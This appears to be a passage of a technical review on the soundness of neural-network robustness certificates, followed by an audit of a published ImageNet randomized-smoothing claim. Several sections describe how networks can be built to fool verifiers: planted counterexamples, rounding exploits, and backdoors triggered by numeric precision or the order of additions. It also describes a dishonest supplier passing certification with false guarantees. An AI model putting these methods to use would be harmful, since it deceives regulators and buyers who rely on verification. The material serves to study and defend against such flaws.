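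Both studies cover only ℓ∞ limits on small images, and most of their experiments use a seven-layer network. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons between randomized smoothing methods are unfair in similar ways, because those papers also differ in their networks, training procedures and settings. Mao and colleagues did not retrain any smoothed classifiers to check this.

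## Checking that the proof holds for the program that runs

A badly tuned competitor makes a comparison unfair, but the certificates in it are still true. Certificates can also be false, which is hard to spot. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier that returns "proved" usually supplies nothing that can be run as a check.

A certificate can be false because the verifier's code contains a mistake, or because the proof assumes exact arithmetic while the computer rounds. Even a certificate that is correct for the network as a mathematical formula can be false for the deployed program, which may round differently or add numbers in a different order.

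A weak but sound certifier understates a defense's robustness, but one with a bug can overstate it. Authors will probably look for a mistake if certified accuracy is surprisingly low, but they have less reason to look if it is surprisingly high. If they count an input as certified whenever any of several verifiers proves it robust, they also count every verifier's false proofs.

### Errors in the verifier's code

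In the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verifiers, the tool Marabou returned "proved" for every test case in a set of vision transformers. No entrant found a counterexample to contradict these results. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) report in *SoundnessBench* that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

The trouble with hard test cases is that nobody knows the right answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained networks with counterexamples that they had chosen in advance:

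1. They generated tiny random inputs, either lists of ten numbers or images of 5 by 5 pixels, and gave each a random label, 0 or 1. Each network got 20 inputs. Ten of these would have a planted counterexample and ten would not, so that developers couldn't assume that every "proved" was wrong.
2. For each of the first ten, they picked a random change that moved every value by at least 98% of the ℓ∞ radius, which was 0.2 or 0.5. The changed input was the planted counterexample.
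3. They trained the network to give the wrong label at the planted point, but stopped pushing once that label led by 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network robust everywhere else. For each input, this training reused the changes that PGD had produced in the last 300 rounds, since training on only the newest change tended to undo earlier progress.
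4. They attacked the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. They discarded any planted case in which an attack found a counterexample.

Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with 260 planted counterexamples. A very thorough attack found no counterexample near 206 of the 260 inputs, or about 79%. On those 206 inputs, accuracy under attack is 100% and true robust accuracy is zero. In the two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, so the attack had to hit a very small target. The result shows that a strong attack can greatly overestimate robustness, but the 79% doesn't estimate how often attacks fail on ordinary networks, because these networks were trained to defeat PGD.

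Zhou and colleagues then ran four verifiers, with a limit of 100 seconds per input. Every "proved" result on the 206 inputs is false. The table gives their percentages as counts.

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | average pooling |
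| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | vision transformers, one network with tanh neurons |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | none (could not run the transformers) |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | none (could not run the transformers) |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. An average-pooling layer slides a square window across an image and outputs the average value inside it. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which computed them as if the window always moved by its own width. In these networks it moved by a different distance, so the library returned incorrect bounds without a warning. The developers of auto_LiRPA have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their tool worked with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but the exact cause is unknown.

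Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak confirmation if they share code. Someone who had checked α,β-CROWN's false proofs with NeuralSAT, using neuron splitting in both, would have found perfect agreement. (The group was partly testing its own work, since one of the paper's authors, Huan Zhang, co-leads the α,β-CROWN team.)

No verifier returned a false proof on the 137 planted inputs for plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks. This is reassuring because most work on certified training uses such networks. But a verifier may avoid false proofs simply because it rarely proves anything. On the networks with one convolutional ReLU layer, α,β-CROWN proved 45% of the inputs without a planted counterexample, PyRAT 25% and the 2023 version of Marabou 7.5%.

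VNN-COMP has included a version of SoundnessBench since 2025, along with another set of problems whose answers are known. For the second set, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 random logic formulas, only half of which can be made true, and encoded each as a small ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula can be made true. This makes it easy to check whether a verifier's answer of "proved" or "refuted" is correct.

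### How the competition settles disagreements

VNN-COMP has no answer key for most of its problems. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to prove it, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 contest. The organizers run the network on the input that the tool supplies. If the input violates the property, every tool that returned "proved" is wrong; otherwise, the tool that reported the counterexample is wrong.

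A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing. One detected error cancels 15 correct answers, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. But a false proof loses 150 points only if some entrant finds a counterexample. Otherwise it earns 10, as Marabou's false proofs could in 2023. Whether the competition catches false proofs therefore depends on how well the entrants search for counterexamples, and SoundnessBench shows that good searches can fail.

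The penalty also seems to stop once a score reaches zero. In the 2026 contest, a tool called Agate had 955 wrong results and 254 correct ones, which would add up to far less than zero, yet its final score was 0. If scores can't go negative, a tool that has already lost all its points on one set of problems can make more mistakes there without lowering its score.

In 2025 the organizers found that some counterexamples broke the property on the entrant's hardware but not on theirs, because the two machines rounded differently. The organizers published two rankings, one that accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on their machine, and another that allowed it to miss by up to one in a million.

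| Tool | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, with tolerance | Place, exact check | Place, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 2 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 5 | 6 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 7 | 7 |

For every tool, the rise in wrong results equals the fall in accepted proofs, so all the new errors were "proved" answers. SobolBox's errors rose eightfold. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, so the organizers' choice of a tolerance of one in a million, instead of zero, decided which of the two ranked higher.

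Some of the new "errors" may be correct proofs. Ladner and colleagues explain in their report on the 2026 contest that a tolerance changes the problem. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds an input that violates only the relaxed version.

### Probabilistic answers scored as proofs

SobolBox runs the network on many sample inputs, searches around the most extreme results for still more extreme ones, and returns "proved" if the resulting range of outputs satisfies the property. The true range may be wider, so SobolBox is reporting a failure to find a counterexample as a proof. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV can produce sound proofs, but for some large networks it uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that infers limits on the outputs from a sample and gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

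The 2025 rules have no separate category for such answers, so an accepted "proved" earned 10 points whether it was based on a proof or a sample. Under the exact check, SobolBox had 1,122 accepted "proofs", more than any tool except α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, but with the tolerance it had 740. Its overall score fell only from 593 to 529, which again suggests a floor on the penalty.

A probabilistic guarantee can be respectable, as randomized smoothing shows, but users need to know its failure probability. The contest's tables of proved cases don't separate probabilistic guarantees from deterministic ones. The 2026 rules kept the same scoring, and another entrant, n2v, also offers probabilistic verification.

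### The 2026 results

For the 2026 contest, the organizers tightened the check. A counterexample now has to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample counts against every tool that returned "proved". If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but no other tool loses any. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers to a borderline problem and both get points. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference environment also rounds and nobody can say what the "true" answer of a rounded computation is.

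α,β-CROWN won again, with 3,164 cases solved and one wrong result. NeuralSAT had 94 wrong results, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2 and CORA 1. The other five of the 13 tools, apart from Agate, had none. These counts mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness alone. Agate's developer, for instance, attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out, which has nothing to do with proofs.

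Vibecheck took second place. Its two developers built it in about two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. It solved 3,108 cases without a detected error, which is a good record for any verifier, though the contest detects a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

### Rounding in the certifier

Computers usually store a network's numbers in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, or double precision, which keeps about 16. After every operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, but the proofs behind bound propagation and randomized smoothing assume exact arithmetic.

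Voráček and Hein use a one-line classifier to show how much can go wrong. It takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns 1 if the result equals x and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic, it would always return 1.

To see what rounding does, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, so that 210/255 becomes 0.824.

- Start at 0 and add noise of 0.00123, so that x = 0.00123. Subtracting 0.824 gives −0.82277, which rounds to −0.823. Adding 0.824 back gives 0.001. This is not x, so the classifier returns 0.
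- Start at 0.824 and add the same noise. The sum, 0.82523, rounds to 0.825, so x = 0.825. Subtracting 0.824 gives 0.001, and adding it back gives 0.825. This is x, so the classifier returns 1.

The last digits therefore reveal which point the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein ran the real version with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. Around 210/255, practically every copy got the label 1. The simple statistical bound they used puts the true share at 99.4% or more, which gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26. The usual Clopper-Pearson bound gives a radius of 1.9. But around 0, only 46% of the copies got the label 1, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there. The two points are 210/255, or about 0.82, apart, so the counterexample is well inside the certified radius.

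The smoothing theorem compares two overlapping clouds of noisy copies. After rounding, each cloud contains only separate values that the computer can store, and some values in one cloud can't occur in the other. A failure caused by this mismatch isn't one of the unlucky draws that α allows for, and more votes would not help.

The difference is small for a single pixel value but builds up over a whole picture. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 picture, one can find another within an ℓ∞ distance of 2/255 that shares almost none of its noisy copies. A noisy copy of the first picture has about a two in ten million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second.

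They used this to build a classifier that recognizes noisy copies of particular pictures. Standard smoothing gives it 100% certified accuracy on their 1,000 two-class CIFAR-10 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, with the usual failure probability of 0.001. Yet every one of those images has a counterexample within a distance of 1.

The classifier memorizes the test images, so nobody would build it by accident. But Voráček and Hein describe how a dishonest company with a leaked test set could combine it with an ordinary network, using the memorized images for inputs near the test set and the ordinary network for all others. The combined system would pass a certification test with false radii and otherwise behave normally.

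Their remedy rounds the noisy picture to whole brightness levels before the network sees it. The program draws these rounded values directly, using random whole numbers and a table of probabilities computed to high precision, so it never adds noise in floating-point arithmetic. The one-line classifier then gets a radius of 0.6, which no longer reaches the counterexample.

The remedy adds almost no running time if the program reuses the same noise for all images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with the remedy and 9.82 without it. With fresh noise for each image, it took 31.7 seconds in the implementation tested. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the certified accuracy of the sound and standard methods never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two images out of 500, and the sound method's was sometimes higher.

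### Searching for the edge of a proof

Verifiers that split a problem until they find the exact answer are more exposed to rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked one called MIPVerify, which turns the question into an optimization problem and passes it to Gurobi. They left the network alone and looked for pictures on which MIPVerify was wrong:

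1. Take a test image that MIPVerify certifies, and darken it until the proof barely succeeds. A brightness factor smaller by less than one in ten million would make it fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong label.
3. Nudge the pixel values at random by up to two ten-millionths, and keep any nudge that brings the wrong label closer, until rounding errors tip the balance.

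They tried this on 32 images of handwritten digits and 32 from CIFAR-10. For each image, they computed the network's convolutional layers in five ways available in PyTorch. They found counterexamples to MIPVerify's proofs in 82 of the 320 cases (26%). The rate was 10% for digits and 41% for CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds more coarsely, accounted for 32 of the 82.

Many of the failures occurred because MIPVerify ran out of time before it had located the edge precisely, so an attacker who allowed more time might succeed more often. But the experiment used pictures darkened to sit almost exactly at the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so it doesn't show that 26% of ordinary certificates are false, or that any certificate for an unaltered test image is false.

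Looser bounds give some accidental protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Its linear bounds fail well before the true edge, and rounding errors are much smaller than that gap. To get false certificates from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network. One of its two final scores is a constant 0.0000001, and the other is zero in theory but is at the point where its ReLU would switch on. A rounding error of more than one ten-millionth changes the label. They found false certificates with all five ways of computing the network.

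Verifying at a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 leaves a safety margin for rounding error. Jia and Rinard object that such a margin guarantees nothing, because whoever designs the network can magnify the effect of rounding. It is still an easy precaution for a network whose designer did not intend to do this.

Voráček and Hein also cite Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), who attacked certified classifiers through rounding errors and found signs of false certificates.

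### When the deployed network is a different function

A verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly can still prove bounds that may not hold for the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the output that the network would have with exact numbers, while a practically sound one correctly bounds every output that the deployed program might produce.

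The two differ because the result of rounded addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the computer works from left to right, since 2⁵³ + 1 needs one binary digit too many and rounds back to 2⁵³. If it computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, the result is 1. Precision matters too, because 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. The order may depend on the processor, the software and how many pictures the program handles at once, and on some systems it varies from run to run.

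Szász and colleagues used these sums to build backdoors. They took a digit classifier that Wong and Kolter had trained for robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and added a neuron that computes such a sum. If the result shows that the program is running in the chosen environment, other added neurons change the label. The network's accuracy is 98.11% normally and 0.11% when the backdoor is active.

They built two backdoors that detect the precision and three that detect the order of addition. They tried those three in eight environments, which differed in software, processor and batch size. They also ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on the first 100 test digits.

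| What the backdoor detects | Environments that activate it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the chosen one of two | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, first version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, second version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, third version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the first version of the order backdoor, the network's accuracy in PyTorch on a graphics processor was 0.11% when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All the verifiers caught this version, as any theoretically sound verifier must, because its sum activates the backdoor in exact arithmetic.

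The precision backdoors and the third of the order backdoors are the most troubling, because every configuration missed them. That third backdoor stayed inactive in all eight environments, but Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still catch it. Nobody can list every order that a future system might use, so they think a verifier should cover all of them. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding the worst order is NP-hard, which would make it impractical for large sums. They proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always give the lowest possible result.

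All of this depends on a network that someone built to deceive. The sums work because the network has weights of about 17 million or nine quadrillion next to weights of 1, a combination that ordinary training is unlikely to produce. The result matters most to people who certify a network they didn't train, such as a regulator or a company that buys a model from a supplier. The supplier could pass the test with a mathematically valid proof and still deliver a program that doesn't behave as the proof says.

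### How often honest work is affected

Code errors are the greatest risk for honest researchers. A layer that auto_LiRPA's developers hadn't anticipated was enough to trigger the pooling bug without any malice, and the bug produced false proofs for up to 100% of the planted inputs on a network. Marabou's 2023 result shows that such errors reach official results. They are most likely when a verifier supports a new kind of layer or network, which is also when fewer other tools can check the answer.

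Rounding affects many more computations but matters only when the correct label's lead is tiny. The 2025 contest gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The six tools other than SobolBox had 6,432 proofs accepted under the exact check, and the tolerance of one in a million overturned 51 of them, or 0.8%. If the same share of certificates failed on a CIFAR-10 network with 64% certified accuracy, that accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point. This is a small drop, but it is at least as large as some of the gaps between the best training methods.

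The true share for ordinary test images is probably lower, because some of those 51 proofs may be correct and the contest's organizers and entrants choose hard problems. Neither Voráček and Hein nor Jia and Rinard found a published certified accuracy that rounding had changed substantially.

Differences between machines occur even without sabotage, and they led the organizers of the 2025 contest to publish two rankings. Szász and colleagues also cite work by Shanmugavelu and others in which reordering additions alone created adversarial inputs. But on a network with ordinary weights, a different order typically changes only the last digits of the scores, so the top class will keep a wide lead.

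### Attacks as an audit

The easiest check is to attack every image that has a certificate. If the certificates are true, no attack within the radius can succeed, so a single success shows something is wrong. The auditor should attack the deployed program, with the same precision, hardware and batch size that customers will use. Jia and Rinard's method is a stronger form of this test because it starts from the inputs on which the proof is closest to failing.

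Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence. SoundnessBench was built so that all the false proofs it exposed would have passed an audit using its own PGD attack with 1,000 restarts. An auditor can learn more from each run by checking individual neurons. The verifier computes limits for every neuron, so the auditor can run the network on random permitted inputs and check that each neuron's value lies within its limits. ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, does this automatically. This check could reveal a bug like the one in the pooling layer even if no input changed the final label.

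Developers can also run SoundnessBench or Manino's formulas after every major change to their code. A second verifier is a useful check if it doesn't share a bound-computing library with the first.

### Sound arithmetic

A verifier can account for rounding by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The limits get slightly wider but still hold for exact arithmetic. Some verifiers based on bound propagation already do this, and PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. For tools like MIPVerify, Jia and Rinard consider a solver that rounds in the safe direction more practical than one that uses exact fractions, which would probably be too slow.

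Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for a deployed program with a fixed, known order of additions if the verifier uses the same order and precision and rounds outward. The guarantee therefore excludes hardware and software that reorder sums unpredictably. Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to state which ways of computing the network their results cover, because switching to a faster convolution method can invalidate a certificate even if the weights stay the same.

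Another approach is to remove the rounding errors from the network. Suppose every neuron's value is a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Then any sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computed sum is always off by less than half of s₀s₁, rounding it to the nearest multiple gives the exact answer on every machine, so the verifier and the deployed program compute the same function. Networks with such coarse numbers have been studied much less, and Jia and Rinard describe robust training for them as relatively unexplored.

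### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write out its proof for a separate program to check. In the earlier example with two ReLU neurons, the verifier may have to search for the slope of 0.5 that makes the proof work, but the checker only has to confirm that 0.5 is between 0 and 1 and recalculate the lower bound of 0.1. For branch and bound, the proof would list every split and the bounds for every piece. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover all permitted inputs and that each bound is above zero. It needs none of the search code, so it can be much shorter than the verifier and easier to get right.

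Some verifiers already produce such proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that the existing method they cite works with only one verifier, so it can't test the others. The organizers of VNN-COMP listed compulsory proofs as a long-term goal in 2025 and 2026, but entrants still have to supply evidence only when they report a counterexample.

A checker must also interpret the network correctly. If it made the same assumption about pooling windows as auto_LiRPA did, it would accept the same false proofs. It would also accept a correct proof about a network with one of Szász and colleagues' precision backdoors, unless it modeled the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

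## Auditing one published claim from start to finish

In June 2022, Carlini and colleagues reported certifying 71% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. Better results have since appeared, but the claim suits an audit because they disclosed most of their choices and at least two other groups have rerun the method.

### The method and what has overtaken it

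Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so researchers who used randomized smoothing usually trained a special classifier for the purpose. Carlini and colleagues instead put a diffusion model in front of an ordinary one. Diffusion models are best known for generating pictures, but they learn to do this by removing noise of many different strengths from training images. For each vote, the program takes four steps:

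1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. It finds the point in the diffusion model's noise schedule that corresponds to σ and rescales the noisy picture to match.
3. It runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
4. It labels the estimate with BEiT-large, a classifier that is right on 88.6% of unaltered ImageNet images.

The smoothing theorem covers this combination without a new proof, and Carlini and colleagues trained neither model themselves.

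They ran the diffusion model only once because each further step adds fresh noise. Running the full series of steps gives sharper pictures, but with invented details that can mislead the classifier. *DensePure* (2022), five months later, addressed this by voting. It cleans each noisy copy 40 times, in ten steps each, and takes the most common of the 40 labels. That requires 400 runs of the diffusion model per noisy copy instead of one. With the same two models, it certified 77.8% of images at radius 0.5.

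The table compares the original figures with two reruns of the method, the second from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025). Each figure is the best result from three noise levels at the given radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Original paper | Rerun in *DensePure* | Rerun by Sun and colleagues | *DensePure*'s own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 74.0% | 70.6% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 59.8% | 52.4% | 67.0% |
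| 1.5 | 38.1% | 47.0% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 31.0% | 24.0% | 42.2% |

Every figure in the last three columns is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that both groups tested 500 images. At radius 0.5, sampling error could explain the differences between the reruns and the original.

At a radius of 1.5, *DensePure*'s rerun is 8.9 points above the original, which is too large a gap to attribute to the sample. One possible cause is the number of votes. The radius is three times the noise level used for it, so with 10,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, an image qualifies only if at most three votes are wrong. With 100,000 votes, about 100 can be wrong, which is more than three times the rate.

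These differences affect later comparisons. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists *DensePure*'s 67.0% at radius 1.0 beside the original 54.3%, a gap of 12.7 points, but the gap in *DensePure*'s own experiments was 7.2 points.

*DensePure* still leads that 2026 comparison. In 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed a new best result on ImageNet after training the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's errors, but the claim is based on only 100 images.

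### The choices behind the 71%

The next table sorts the choices by whether earlier practice had fixed them. "Undisclosed" means the paper doesn't state the choice. Readers can look for missing values in the released code, but its default settings may not be the ones that produced a published figure.

| Choice | What Carlini and colleagues report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | ℓ2 | Fixed by convention |
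| Radius | Results at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0, with 0.5 in the abstract | List fixed by convention; headline radius disclosed but free |
| Noise level σ | The best of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 at each radius | Fixed by convention |
| Sampling budget N | 10,000 votes | Disclosed but free |
| Failure probability α | No value | Undisclosed |
| Number of images | 1,000 | Disclosed but free |
| Which images | "Randomly selected" | Undisclosed |
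| Abstentions | The prediction program may abstain; no rule for counting this | Undisclosed |
| Models | Both named | Disclosed but free; selection procedure undisclosed |
| Arithmetic | A conversion between pixel scales, but no numerical precision | Partly undisclosed |

The headline uses the radius at which the method does best against its competitors. It beats the best earlier method by 14.1 points at a radius of 0.5 and by 9.7 at 1.0. It trails at the three larger radii, by as much as 10.3 points at 3.0. Carlini and colleagues print all five results, so a reader who wants protection against larger changes can see that other methods did better there.

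They tested the customary three levels of σ, although they point out that their method would work at other levels without training a new denoiser. The headline figure comes from σ = 0.25. On the same images, σ = 0.5 gave 67.8% and σ = 1.0 gave 50.0%. Choosing the best σ on the test images can inflate a result, but probably not by much here, because the second-best level was 3.3 points behind. Sun and colleagues also found that σ = 0.25 did best, by 6.2 points.

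The classifier with 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 certifies nothing at 1.0, so the 54.3% listed there must come from a different classifier. Sun and colleagues built a single classifier that covers the whole range. A first smoothed model picks σ for each image, and a second vote at that σ picks the label. The two votes share the failure probability α. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ stays constant and the radius certified for the label. Taking the smaller radius avoids the flaw in earlier schemes that chose σ separately for each image. The classifier's certified accuracy is 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 33.6% at 1.5.

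A larger N would probably have certified slightly more images. To certify radius 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the right label's true share of the votes must be at least 97.7%. With α = 0.001 and the 10,000 votes used here, the label must win about 98.2% of those counted. With the more usual 100,000 votes, 97.9% would be enough.

The missing α hardly affects the 71.1%, but it does affect how strong the guarantee is. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.05 would lower the required votes only from about 9,820 to about 9,800. It would also raise the limit on the expected number of false certificates among the 1,000 images from one to 50. Sun and colleagues got 70.6% with the customary 0.001 and the same σ and N, so the original result doesn't seem to depend on an unusual α.

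The number of images is also a free choice, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used only 250 with the same two models. Carlini and colleagues say their images come from the "ImageNet test set", but the labels of the official test set aren't public, so they presumably mean the validation set. They don't give a random seed or a list of the images. The best result from ten random samples of 1,000 would typically be about 2.2 points too high, but there is no sign that they drew more than one sample.

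If Carlini and colleagues left abstentions out of the denominator instead of counting them as failures, the effect was probably small. At the 1% abstention rate that Cohen and colleagues saw with 10,000 votes, including abstentions would lower 71.1% to 70.4%.

The choice of classifier matters more. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues report results for four classifiers, with certified accuracy at radius 0.5 ranging from 55.7% to 65.5%. On ImageNet, they report results for only one classifier and don't say whether they tried others. Looking for a better classifier is reasonable because it makes the defense more robust, but the search should use images outside the test set.

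BEiT-large was also trained on more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains, unlike most of the competing methods. Carlini and colleagues mark this in their table. When *DensePure* reran the method with a classifier trained only on the standard set, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 76% to 67%. Some of the 14-point lead therefore probably comes from better training data and a stronger classifier.

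The diffusion model expects pixel values from −1 to 1, while the field measures radii on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore halve the radius, and they must also double the noise to keep σ = 0.25 on the usual scale. If they had halved the radius without doubling the noise, the largest possible radius would be about 0.40, and certified accuracy at 0.5 would be zero. The table rules out that mistake, but it can't rule out a double omission. If they had forgotten both steps, the pattern of zeros would be the same and the radius would be twice as large as it should be.

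The other detail is the size of the picture. Carlini and colleagues report results for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, but according to *DensePure*, the diffusion model works at 256 by 256. They don't say whether the program enlarges a picture before or after adding the noise. If it enlarges the picture first, the radius applies to the larger picture. Enlarging a smooth change by that factor increases its ℓ2 norm by about 14%, so a radius of 0.5 on the larger picture would correspond to about 0.44 on the smaller one.

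They don't mention floating-point rounding either. Voráček and Hein found that rounding made little difference for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but they didn't test a diffusion model.

### Sampling error and the size of the guarantee

For 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.711 × 0.289/1000), or 2.8 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 68.3% to 73.9%.

This interval is for new images from the same source. Separately, some certificates on the 1,000 tested images may be false. If α is 0.001, Cohen and colleagues' correction for these errors gives 99.9% confidence that the smoothed classifier is correct and robust on at least 70.5% of the tested images.

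The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, or about a third of a brightness level, so the certificate doesn't cover moving every value by one level. An attacker could stay within it by moving about 16,250 of the 150,528 values (11%) by one level each, or by moving a single value by 127 levels, half the range from black to white.

### The claim in full

The abstract already gives the norm, the radius and the dataset, which is more than many headlines do. A fuller version would be:

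> We classify an image by majority vote over noisy copies, after cleaning each copy with one step of a named diffusion model and labeling it with BEiT-large. The noise level, σ = 0.25, was the best of three on the test images. On 1,000 random ImageNet images, this classifier was right on 82.8%. On 71.1% (95% interval 68.3% to 73.9%), it was right and had a certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That radius guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of a third of one brightness level. Each certificate used 10,000 votes and is false with probability at most α = [value missing from the paper].

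### A statement to register in advance

Authors know almost everything in that claim before they certify the first image. The exceptions are the two accuracies and the interval. They could therefore publish the rest beforehand, with a date, in a form like this:

> We will certify [models and version of the weights] with [program and version], using [numerical precision and hardware]. Our main result will be certified accuracy at [norm and radius] on [images, chosen by a stated rule], with pixel values in [range] and picture size [size]. We will use σ = [value], N = [value], α = [value] and random seed [value], and certify each image once. Misclassified images, abstentions and unfinished runs will count as failures. We chose the models and σ using [other images]. We will compare our result with [methods], tuned by [procedure] and tested on the same images. We will report any departure from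 this plan.

For a deterministic certificate, authors would register the verifier and its time limit per image instead of σ, N, α and the seed. Authors could still report other radii and noise levels, as long as they label the registered result as the main one.

Registration would have changed little in this case, since most of the choices followed custom and the reruns match the headline result. It would have supplied α, the list of images and the rule for abstentions in a few lines of text.

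Registering a plan can't stop authors from secretly running the whole experiment first. A partial remedy is to choose the test images using a random number published only after registration, such as a lottery result. The authors would then register without knowing which images they had to do well on.

### What readers can check without rerunning anything

Several checks need only the paper and a calculator:

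- **Norm and sampling error.** The ℓ∞ radius follows from the ℓ2 radius and the size of the picture, and the confidence interval follows from the number of images.
- **Largest possible radius.** With 10,000 votes and α = 0.001, no radius can exceed 3.20σ. The published figures fall to zero where they should. This is only a weak check on α, because any value between about one in a million and 0.7 would give the same zeros.
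- **One classifier or several.** A table in the appendix lists the results separately for each σ, so readers can see which figures belong together.
- **Number of images.** With 500 images, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.2. Seven of the 12 different nonzero figures in that table are not, which fits the stated 1,000.
- **Agreement between text and tables.** Carlini and colleagues write that they outperform earlier methods on ImageNet up to radius 2, but their table shows another method ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. They also put their deficit at radius 3 at 7 points, while the table gives 13.1% against 23.4%.

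None of this shows which images they used, how they counted abstentions or whether the code has a bug. A log could list the file name, true label, predicted label and certified radius for each of the 1,000 images. That would settle the first two questions and let later authors compare methods image by image.
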